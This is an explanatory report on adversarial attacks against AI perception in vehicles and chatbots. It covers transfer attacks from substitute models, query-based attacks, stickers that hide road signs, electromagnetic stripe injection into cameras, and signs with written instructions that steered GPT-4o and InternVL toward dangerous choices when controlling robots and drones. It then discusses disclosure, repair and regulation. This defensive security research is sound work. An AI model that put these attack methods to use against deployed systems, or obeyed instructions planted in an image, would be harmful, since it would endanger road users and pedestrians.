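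In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) considered an opponent who wants to hide a vehicle from military surveillance. They argue that an opponent who can transmit false echoes into a radar image has no reason to settle for noise that fools only the software, because false echoes can fool a human analyst too. They did not test a transmitter, but they simulated metal reflectors about 30 centimetres wide on vehicles in radar images, which lowered a recogniser's score from 57 to 32 on a 100-point scale. To place the reflectors, an attacker would only need to know where the vehicles were. Retraining on such images brought the score back to 56.

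The team also compared crude and tuned attacks on software that identifies speakers by voice. The software recognised 82% of undisturbed recordings and 70% after a tuned attack, but only 32% after a crude attack that lowered the sampling rate. The comparison somewhat favours the crude method, because the tuned attack came from research on transcription rather than speaker identification.

### Substitute models

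An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output, then change all the pixels in the most harmful direction. Without the weights, an attacker can do the calculation on a substitute model and test whether the attack transfers, meaning that the resulting image also works on the target.

Many attacks on models that describe images use a version of this calculation. The attacker looks for a small change *δ* to an image *x* that maximises

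cos( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*x*<sub>target</sub>) ), with |*δ*| ≤ *ε*

Here *f* is the list of numbers the substitute uses to represent an image, and *x*<sub>target</sub> is a picture of what the attacker wants the victim to see. The cosine measures how closely the two lists agree, and *ε* limits the change to an amount too small for people to notice. Transfer works because models trained on similar data tend to represent images similarly.

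The RAND team measured how much inside knowledge of a model helps an attacker. They trained a small network that sorted tiny pictures into ten classes with 73% accuracy, then attacked it at five levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
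| None of these | 18% |

Keeping the model completely secret raised its accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points, to 18%, which is little better than guessing among ten classes. But the experiment probably understates the value of secrecy for a car. The pictures were so uniform that, as the team acknowledges, any substitute model may have ended up much like the target, and the attacker could also change every pixel digitally.

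The choice of substitute matters more with larger models. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes attacks on AI agents that shop from images of products. Images calculated on a single open model fooled OpenAI's closed GPT-4o in 13% to 16% of cases. Using two open models together raised the rate to 41%, and using four raised it only to 45%. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that attacks transfer substantially less well when the substitute's image-processing part differs from the target's. A manufacturer that builds on a popular open component therefore gives attackers a good substitute, even if it keeps the finished model secret.

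### Querying the real model

An attacker can also learn from the target's answers. If the model returns a score *L* for each input, two queries reveal how the score changes in a chosen direction *u*:

slope ≈ ( *L*(*x* + *hu*) − *L*(*x* − *hu*) ) / 2*h*

where *h* is a small step. A colour image with 2 million pixels has 6 million values, so testing each one separately would take 12 million queries. Practical methods test many values at once or take a first guess from a substitute. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, combine both. They judge such attacks by whether the altered image survives compression, escapes automatic detection and looks normal to people, and find that existing methods tend to achieve one of these at the expense of the others.

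A radio attacker has far fewer values to adjust. Suppose a stripe attack allows 20 positions, 5 widths and 5 stripe counts. An attacker could test all 500 combinations on a purchased camera in about eight minutes, at one per second. The result would hold only for the scene in front of the camera, so the attacker would have to look for a pattern that works in many scenes.

*CamPI* applies this idea to stripes injected through a camera's power supply. The study optimised the signal in simulations with seven image classifiers, both with and without access to the model, and then injected optimised signals into a physical camera. The signal entered through a wire, so the experiment does not show that a transmitter could deliver the same pattern through the air.

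### Results against closed image models

Researchers have tested transfer most thoroughly on commercial chatbots that accept images. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used open models to prepare attack images for three closed models. Their attack succeeded in 60% of cases against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. An earlier version of the method had reached 40%, 40% and 85%.

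The improvement came from a better calculation on the substitutes. The older method compared one small section of the image at a time with the target picture, and the changes it suggested varied widely between sections. Zhao and colleagues averaged the suggested changes over several sections, so that changes useful for only one section largely cancelled out. Better attack methods can therefore reduce the protection a model gets from secrecy, even if the model itself doesn't change.

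Success rates also depend on what counts as success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) applied a strict test of how closely the model's answer matched the attacker's target, and its best method succeeded in 17.7% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 30.7% against Claude 4.7. *JECA²* (2026), which attacks models that detect forged images, reports a transfer rate of 38.5% between two specialised open models but only 11.9–18.2% to closed general-purpose ones. Random noise achieved 2.7%. The study treats the closed-model result as a measurable weakening, not a strong practical attack.

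*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that an attacker doesn't need special access. In its examples, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a picture of a panda as a dog when used through their ordinary web pages.

All of these attacks change digital image files. A radio attacker can't set millions of pixels on a CMOS camera individually, so the rates are weak evidence about interference. The closest radio result comes from a simulation by Xing and colleagues. Disturbances calculated on one radar network often worked against another, but the simulation didn't include any closed commercial products.

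### Printed attacks on commercial cars

Attacks that transfer between research models often fail on production cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested printed stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four recent cars, all from best-selling US brands. The researchers made the stickers using three published methods and two open detectors, then drove the cars past the stickered signs at 8 kilometres per hour, with three runs for each of 30 combinations of method, detector, car and sign.

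Two combinations worked every time and 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% when transferring attacks to other systems. Those reported rates were also poor predictors of which method would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. A method with a reported rate of 18.9% hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs, but only when the team had prepared the sticker on Faster R-CNN rather than YOLO v5.

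The team found one possible reason by watching the dashboard. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car might detect it, while a false sign has to succeed only once. If an attack has a probability *p* of succeeding at each of *n* independent moments, then

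*P*(hide) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup> and *P*(add) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An attack that hides the sign must work every time, so one that works 90% of the time succeeds over ten moments in only 35% of cases. A false sign has to appear only once, so an attack that creates one just 10% of the time succeeds in 65% of cases over the same ten moments.

This memory can't explain all the failed attacks. The car that the stickers fooled remembers stop signs, and the only car without such a memory resisted every attack. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the failures either. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the memory in tests on research models, the success rates of some attacks fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker knew the whole model. A car's overall system design may therefore protect it more than keeping its weights secret.

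One of the purple stripes that Jiang and colleagues injected on the bench made a detector mistake a traffic light for a stop sign. A car that stores each detected sign might act on such an error after the stripe is gone, though the stickers are not evidence that radio interference would have this effect.

An attacker who knows everything about the model can still fail if the sensor doesn't capture the attack clearly. The RAND team used full knowledge of three detectors to design printed patches, then fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. In digital tests, patches had reduced detection to almost nothing. The printed patches stopped working when the drone was more than about 30 metres up, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

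### Misleading signs on GPT-4o and InternVL

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of attack on a closed model, GPT-4o, and on InternVL, whose weights are public. The models controlled robots and simulated drones, and the team showed them signs with written instructions, such as "Proceed" at a crossing full of pedestrians. The team tried different wordings and colours, kept those that worked, and then tested them on new images. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

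| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a landing site | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* describes InternVL as the more robust model, and the signs did change its answers less often. But without any sign, it already gave the dangerous answer in up to a third of cases. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better reading, which lets it understand a sign even when the colours are poorly chosen.

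Secret weights did not prevent the attack on GPT-4o. The comparison doesn't show whether closing a model makes it safer, because the team queried both models from outside, without using InternVL's public weights, and the models differ in much more than openness. The attacker also didn't need to understand why the attack worked. In UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, Alvaro Cardenas, one of the study's leaders, says that researchers don't yet understand why such models react as they do. The attack needed a readable sign, which radio interference with a car camera has not produced.

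### The case for secrecy

Secrecy can make a precise, repeatable attack harder. An attacker without the weights has to collect data, train substitutes and test the result, which may work on one car but not the next. The RAND team therefore recommends protecting weights and training data, although it acknowledges in a note that the measured advantage to the attacker was minor and that the defender should weigh it against the cost of protection. The delay alone may be useful if the manufacturer changes the model in the meantime.

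Keeping alarm thresholds secret can limit radio attacks. Suppose a car raises an alarm when its radar and camera distances differ too much. An attacker who knows the limit is 12 metres can shift the radar distance by up to that much, but one who knows only that it could be 8 or 12 has to stay below 8 to be sure of avoiding the alarm. Similarly, an attacker who knows how many suspicious frames trigger a takeover request can pause before reaching that number.

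However, an attacker who owns the same car can search for the threshold without fear of alarms. If each test halves the possible range, an attacker who starts with 0 to 16 metres can narrow it to half a metre in five tests, or somewhat more tests if noise makes repeats necessary. This works only if the car reacts visibly. The attacker learns much less from a car that silently gives a suspect sensor less weight or just records the alarm.

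### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can change a key after a leak, but it can't easily replace the whole system. Security engineers have since applied the principle to many systems other than ciphers.

Keeping model weights secret is a weak defense because every car with the same software carries the same weights, so a single leak exposes every such car. The RAND team tested replaceable weights by dividing the training data among three models and keeping two in reserve in case someone stole the first. Each model had less data to learn from and was easier to fool. An attacker with no inside knowledge reduced their accuracy to between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Secretly shuffling the pixels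 before they reached the model made attacks much less effective, but it also cut the model's normal accuracy by 20%.

Some of the sensor checks follow the principle much better. A radar that gives each sweep a random starting phase can use a published method, because an attacker who predicts the sweeps still doesn't know the next phase. The secret lasts for a fraction of a second and differs in every car. A manufacturer could similarly vary alarm thresholds at random within a safe range, so that tests on one car would reveal less about another.

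Hardware details are the hardest to keep secret once a product is on sale. Attackers can buy the camera, lidar or complete car, find the frequencies at which it is vulnerable in a workshop, and repeat the measurement as often as they like. They may not even need to buy a radar, since *MadRadar* estimated the victim's settings from its transmissions. A robotaxi company that builds its own sensors and sells neither them nor its cars can keep more secret. An outsider can still ride in its cars and record what they transmit, but can't easily take one apart or test interference on it for weeks unnoticed.

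## Finding and repairing the weakness when the model is closed

Secrecy slows attackers, but it also slows researchers trying to get faults repaired. An outsider can buy a car and discover that its camera fails under interference. Finding the cause usually takes data from inside the sensor, and only the manufacturer can install a repair in every car.

| Stage | What it takes | What an outsider has with a closed car |
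|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The product and a lawful place to transmit | Both, at a price |
| Diagnosis | Raw sensor data, error records, driver code | Mostly the car's visible behaviour |
| Disclosure | A contact at the company that can change the faulty part | The carmaker's address, but not always the supplier's |
| Repair | Control of the hardware, software or model | None |
| Verification | The old and new versions, and the original attack | Both versions, if some unrepaired cars remain |

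### Discovery and diagnosis

Testing cars with closed models is slow but possible. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to drive past 14 signs three times each on the empty roof of a car park. They estimate that 30 runs per sign, a common minimum for statistical tests, would take at least ten hours, and the changing daylight would affect the results. In radio tests, a strong transmitter may also have to stay in a shielded chamber, where a car can't drive normally. Jin and colleagues say that testing their lidar attack on a commercial self-driving vehicle may require the manufacturer's permission and help.

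The purple stripes show how much access helps with diagnosis. Phone owners had complained about them for years, but Jiang and colleagues traced the cause on the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer whose camera driver code is public. The computer logged many transmission errors while the stripes appeared. In the code, the team found a status register that records such errors, and the engineers who wrote the driver confirmed that the chip discards the affected rows. Phone makers may have found the same cause internally, but phone owners can see only the stripes.

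Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* describes a laser attack that made a lidar delete real obstacles from its data. S. Hrushikesh Bhupathiraju, who also worked on *EMI-LiDAR*, said that identifying the cause was the most challenging part because the team had to treat the proprietary sensor as a black box. The data pass through several layers of processing, any of which could have removed the obstacles. If the lidar's own software deletes them, its manufacturer has to change it, but a carmaker can correct a filter in its own software.

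### What research on open systems misses

Because closed systems are hard to study, much of the evidence comes from the open-source driving systems Autoware, openpilot and Baidu's Apollo. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used Apollo and Autoware to test 3D-printed objects that neither the camera nor the lidar detected. They had no access to Waymo's or Cruise's software, so they chose the accessible systems closest to those in industry. They warn that results from two systems may not show how well such an attack transfers in general.

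Even an open system may depend on closed parts. Openpilot supports more than 300 car models, and its public code let Chen and colleagues insert false distances directly into the running software. But emergency braking is built into the car. Some models use a separate sensor for it, others may rely on the same falsified data, and some may switch it off while driver assistance is active. Openpilot's code doesn't show which applies to a particular car, so the team had to simulate all three possibilities. Emergency braking worked far better with a separate sensor than with the falsified data.

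A hidden design feature can also mislead defenders about which attack matters more. Wang and colleagues printed stop signs using a published attack method and tested them outdoors on a research model that the attacker knew completely. When they judged each image separately, hiding a sign succeeded about three times as often as creating a false one. When they accounted for the memory for signs that they had discovered in commercial cars, hiding succeeded in 45.1% of cases and creating in 87.6%.

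Open code makes it much easier to search for programming errors. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes scanning successive versions of open driving software for such errors. Two researchers independently checked a sample of the results, and the team reported representative errors to the developers of Apollo and Autoware. But a code scan can't find hardware faults such as a badly shielded cable.

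### What only the manufacturer has

A manufacturer's fleet encounters rare faults much sooner than a research group does. If interference disturbs a camera once in 100,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, will encounter it about once a day. Researchers who drive one car ten hours a day would wait about 27 years on average.

The manufacturer can also connect measuring equipment to the camera cable, replay the raw images through the exact model in the car, and send new software to the whole fleet. Publishing a model's weights would give outsiders none of these advantages. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) describes one such software update, though not to a perception system. After researchers broke into a Tesla that automatically joined a familiar Wi-Fi network, the company secured the Wi-Fi and browser software over the air.

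But the fleet helps only if the cars record the right data. If the camera's receiver discards damaged rows without counting them, even 100,000 cars will produce no evidence of the cause. An engineer who sees only that detection failed briefly at a junction may blame low sun. Carmakers also buy sensors and chips from suppliers, and may have no more access to the suppliers' software than outsiders do.

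### Disclosure and manufacturers' responses

Suppliers also complicate disclosure. *RollBack* (2022) describes an attack on wireless car keys. The researchers expected carmakers to ask which vehicles were affected, so they kept testing until the pattern pointed to a key supplier rather than a car brand. One of their attempts to make contact got no response. The chip maker NXP met them in March 2022, and the vulnerability was confirmed at that meeting. A camera fault could raise the same difficulty, because the sensor, cable and receiver may come from three companies, none of which controls the whole path.

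Researchers who study sensor attacks routinely inform the companies concerned. By 18 May 2021, Cao and colleagues had contacted 31 developers of self-driving vehicles, and nineteen had replied. Most of those nineteen were still investigating whether the attack affected them, and some had met the team. Shen and colleagues received similar responses from the companies they told about satellite spoofing. Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars they tested. Jin and colleagues gave the lidar makers Ouster and RoboSense instructions for reproducing their attack, along with possible countermeasures. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which includes an attack with a flashlight, describes similar reports to companies and to the people who maintain the affected models.

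None of these accounts describes a completed repair. A company that stays silent may have rejected the report, quietly repaired the fault or not yet started work on it, and outsiders can't easily tell which. With open software, anyone can at least check whether the code has changed. Even a company that replies may commit to little. When Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek asked the drone maker DJI whether it would protect its drones against attacks that use electromagnetic pulses to disrupt a chip, the company said it always did its best to resolve vulnerabilities and promised to keep him informed.

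Research on ordinary software gives mixed evidence on whether openness speeds up repair. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that open-source developers released security fixes faster than closed-source ones, and that public disclosure made a fix about two and a half times as likely at any given moment. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared 17 software packages and concluded that a developer's own policy mattered more than whether the code was open. Both studies are weak evidence about a fault that may require a new cable to repair, because they deal with code that a developer can change centrally.

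### Repairs and the access they require

Only one of the main repairs for the purple stripes requires access to the perception model's weights.

| Repair | Part that changes | Does it require the weights? | Can an update deliver it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield the cable | Hardware | No | No |
| Report damaged rows | Camera driver | No | Yes, if the receiver registers the errors |
| Leave a gap for each lost row | Camera receiver | No | Depends on the chip |
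| Give a disturbed camera less influence | Sensor fusion | No, unless the fusion is learned | Yes |
| Retrain on images with stripes | Perception model | Yes | Yes |

Shielding acts earliest, but someone has to fit it to every car already on the road. Jin and colleagues note that shields and filters also make a lidar more complex and expensive.

The next two repairs may require different people. On the Raspberry Pi, a programmer with access to the driver could make it pass on the errors the chip registers. But if the driver can't stop the chip from closing the gaps, the chip's manufacturer has to. Jiang and colleagues recommend that camera makers follow the error-handling advice of the industry group behind the cable standard.

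Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-ESIA*, measured how much of the damage comes from the wrong colours. They simulated lost rows in 495 photographs, with and without the coloured stripes, and gave both versions to an image classifier. The stripes accounted for about 74% of the drop in accuracy. If an attack lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points, a receiver that left gaps where rows were lost might therefore prevent about 30 points of that drop without any change to the model. The experiment covered only one classifier, and a detector looking for small, distant cars may suffer more from the missing rows.

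Kang and colleagues also tried replacing each lost pixel with the median of the surrounding ones. This recovered part of the accuracy, but less as more rows disappeared. The method is simple enough for a small processor, but it requires information about which rows are missing. The simulation supplied that information, but in a real car it would have to come from the receiver.

A new fusion rule could use the same information, for example by ignoring a camera for half a second after several rows fail. A programmer could add such a rule without access to the perception model's internals, but would need to know how the car behaves without that camera.

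### Retraining on simulated interference

Retraining requires many examples of disturbed images, which are slow to produce on a bench. In *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) needed 96 seconds to set up and record each attacked image, but only 0.49 seconds to simulate one. At these rates, 10,000 images would take 11 days of non-stop work to record or 82 minutes to simulate.

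The simulation removes chosen rows from a raw image, as an attack would, and then reconstructs the colours. To check it, the team recorded real attacks on four camera sensors, worked out which rows had disappeared, and deleted the same rows from clean images. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simulated raw images scored about 0.9 against images from the real attacks, as high as two clean pictures of the same scene compared with each other. Deleting random rows gave a score of about 0.5.

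The team then retrained three detectors on 700 simulated images and tested them on 300 others. The scores, where higher is better, combine how reliably a detector finds objects and how accurately it places boxes around them.

| Detector | Clean images, original model | Stripes, original model | Stripes, after training on clean images | Stripes, after training on stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
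| YOLOX | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Retraining with striped images reduced DETR's loss from 55% to 37%. Extra training without stripes, shown in the third column of scores, made DETR and YOLOX worse, so their improvement came from the striped images. For Faster R-CNN, the extra training alone accounts for about half of the gain.

This is a useful improvement, but it does not fully repair the weakness. DETR still lost more than a third of its performance, and the team did not test the retrained models on images from real attacks. The published scores also do not cover clean images, which matter because a car spends almost all its time without interference. Retraining on lost rows may not help against other patterns, such as the translucent bands in *Rainbow Artifacts*.

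A manufacturer could do this better than outsiders because it has the weights, the training data and the camera's image processing. Zhang and colleagues used a standard method of reconstructing colours, whereas commercial cameras use proprietary processing that may change how the stripes look.

With open weights, an outsider could retrain the model, measure the gain and send the results to the manufacturer. But the cable would still lose the same rows, and retraining can't recover a pedestrian who was visible only in those rows. The outsider also couldn't install the new model in other people's cars, and a car that accepts only software signed by its manufacturer would reject the model even if the car's owner tried to install it.

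### Checking a closed repair

An outsider can sometimes verify a repair without the manufacturer's help. The best example involves a truck's brakes rather than its perception. In late 2024, three North American truck manufacturers began a recall over a brake controller made by Bendix. The recall eventually covered an estimated 450,000 units. Noise on the power line that also carries data between truck and trailer could corrupt the controller's memory and shut it down. A software update was meant to prevent this. Earlier research had shown that a radio transmitter can inject signals into the same line.

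Gardiner (2026), in *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff*, examined the update without the source code. Gardiner could not read the controller's software through the normal diagnostic connection, but the chip's protection against copying through its debugging port was not switched on. Gardiner could therefore use that port to read the software of three controllers before and after the update. The update deleted 104 to 127 functions in each controller, changed 11 to 13 and added none.

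Almost all the deleted code processed messages from the trailer line that the brake controller did not need. It contained errors that let an attacker crash the controller or run a program on it, and a fixed password for disabling traction control. In low-speed tests on two moving trucks, using a wired signal in place of radio injection, the crashes disabled the anti-lock brakes until someone disconnected the battery. Gardiner concluded that the safety recall had also closed a security hole. A simple program that sends unusual messages could have found two of the crashes without access to the code.

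Comparing two versions of a program can show that a dangerous function is gone, but it would reveal less about a perception model. Retraining can change millions of weights slightly, and those changes don't show whether the model now handles stripes correctly. A tester has to repeat the attack on both versions, which can be difficult after an update has reached every vehicle. The truck owner who hosted Gardiner's first road test had no unrepaired controllers left, so Gardiner had to reinstall the old software on one. If the repair is a new shield, the tester should also search for vulnerable frequencies again, because changing the cable or its surroundings may shift them.

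### Rules on security, updates and recalls

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. They must monitor attacks and newly found weaknesses, respond within a reasonable time and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes forged satellite-navigation messages and interference with sensors. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not use it. The regulation lets authorities and their technical experts ask for evidence, but it gives independent researchers no right to see it.

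Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates from tampering, keep track of versions and make sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle safe. They must also check whether an update affects a function that an authority has approved. If a retrained perception model changes how an approved lane-keeping system performs, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval before releasing the model. This can delay a central update that would otherwise be quick to deliver.

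In the United States, a manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must notify the road-safety regulator NHTSA within five working days and offer a free repair, which can be a software update. Recalls can also address security weaknesses. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely. But the law requires a recall only when a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and a bench experiment with an antenna 5 centimetres from a camera may not establish one. The recall system also gives owners more information about the remedy than the cause. Truck owners could receive the update that removed the fixed password without knowing about the password.

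US copyright law generally forbids bypassing the digital locks on software, but an exemption allows it for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, if the researchers work in a setting designed to avoid harm. The Copyright Office renewed the exemption in October 2024, and it runs until October 2027. It doesn't oblige manufacturers to provide code, logs or keys, and radio and computer-crime laws still apply. The exemption refers to computer programs, so it is less certain to cover a file of model weights. A separate exemption from 2024 lets vehicle owners bypass locks to read and share operational data, which helps only if the car has stored the relevant readings.

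### Access without publishing the model

A manufacturer could give researchers much of what they need without releasing the weights. For the purple stripes, the raw images, the values of the covered pixels and the number of damaged rows would be most useful. Researchers could learn where the error arises by disturbing the camera on a bench and sending the recorded images to the manufacturer, which would run them through its closed model and return the detections.

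This arrangement requires some trust in the manufacturer, which could run a different version of the model or leave out bad results. An independent laboratory could reduce the need for that trust by testing the production version under a confidentiality agreement. It could publish the test method, the failure rates and whether the repair worked, but not the code or the exact alarm thresholds. The agreement should set a date after which the laboratory may publish even if the manufacturer objects. A weakness in a cable may need a later date than a software error, because the manufacturer has to design, produce and fit a new part.

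Shared recordings would help more people. Zhang and colleagues found no public collection of images from real electromagnetic attacks and had to make their own. Several manufacturers could contribute raw images from bench tests, which contain no passengers or passers-by. Recordings from the road would be more realistic, but they show faces and number plates, and blurring these in a raw image could destroy the traces that researchers need. For road data, companies could begin by sharing the error counts and the time and approximate place of each disturbance.
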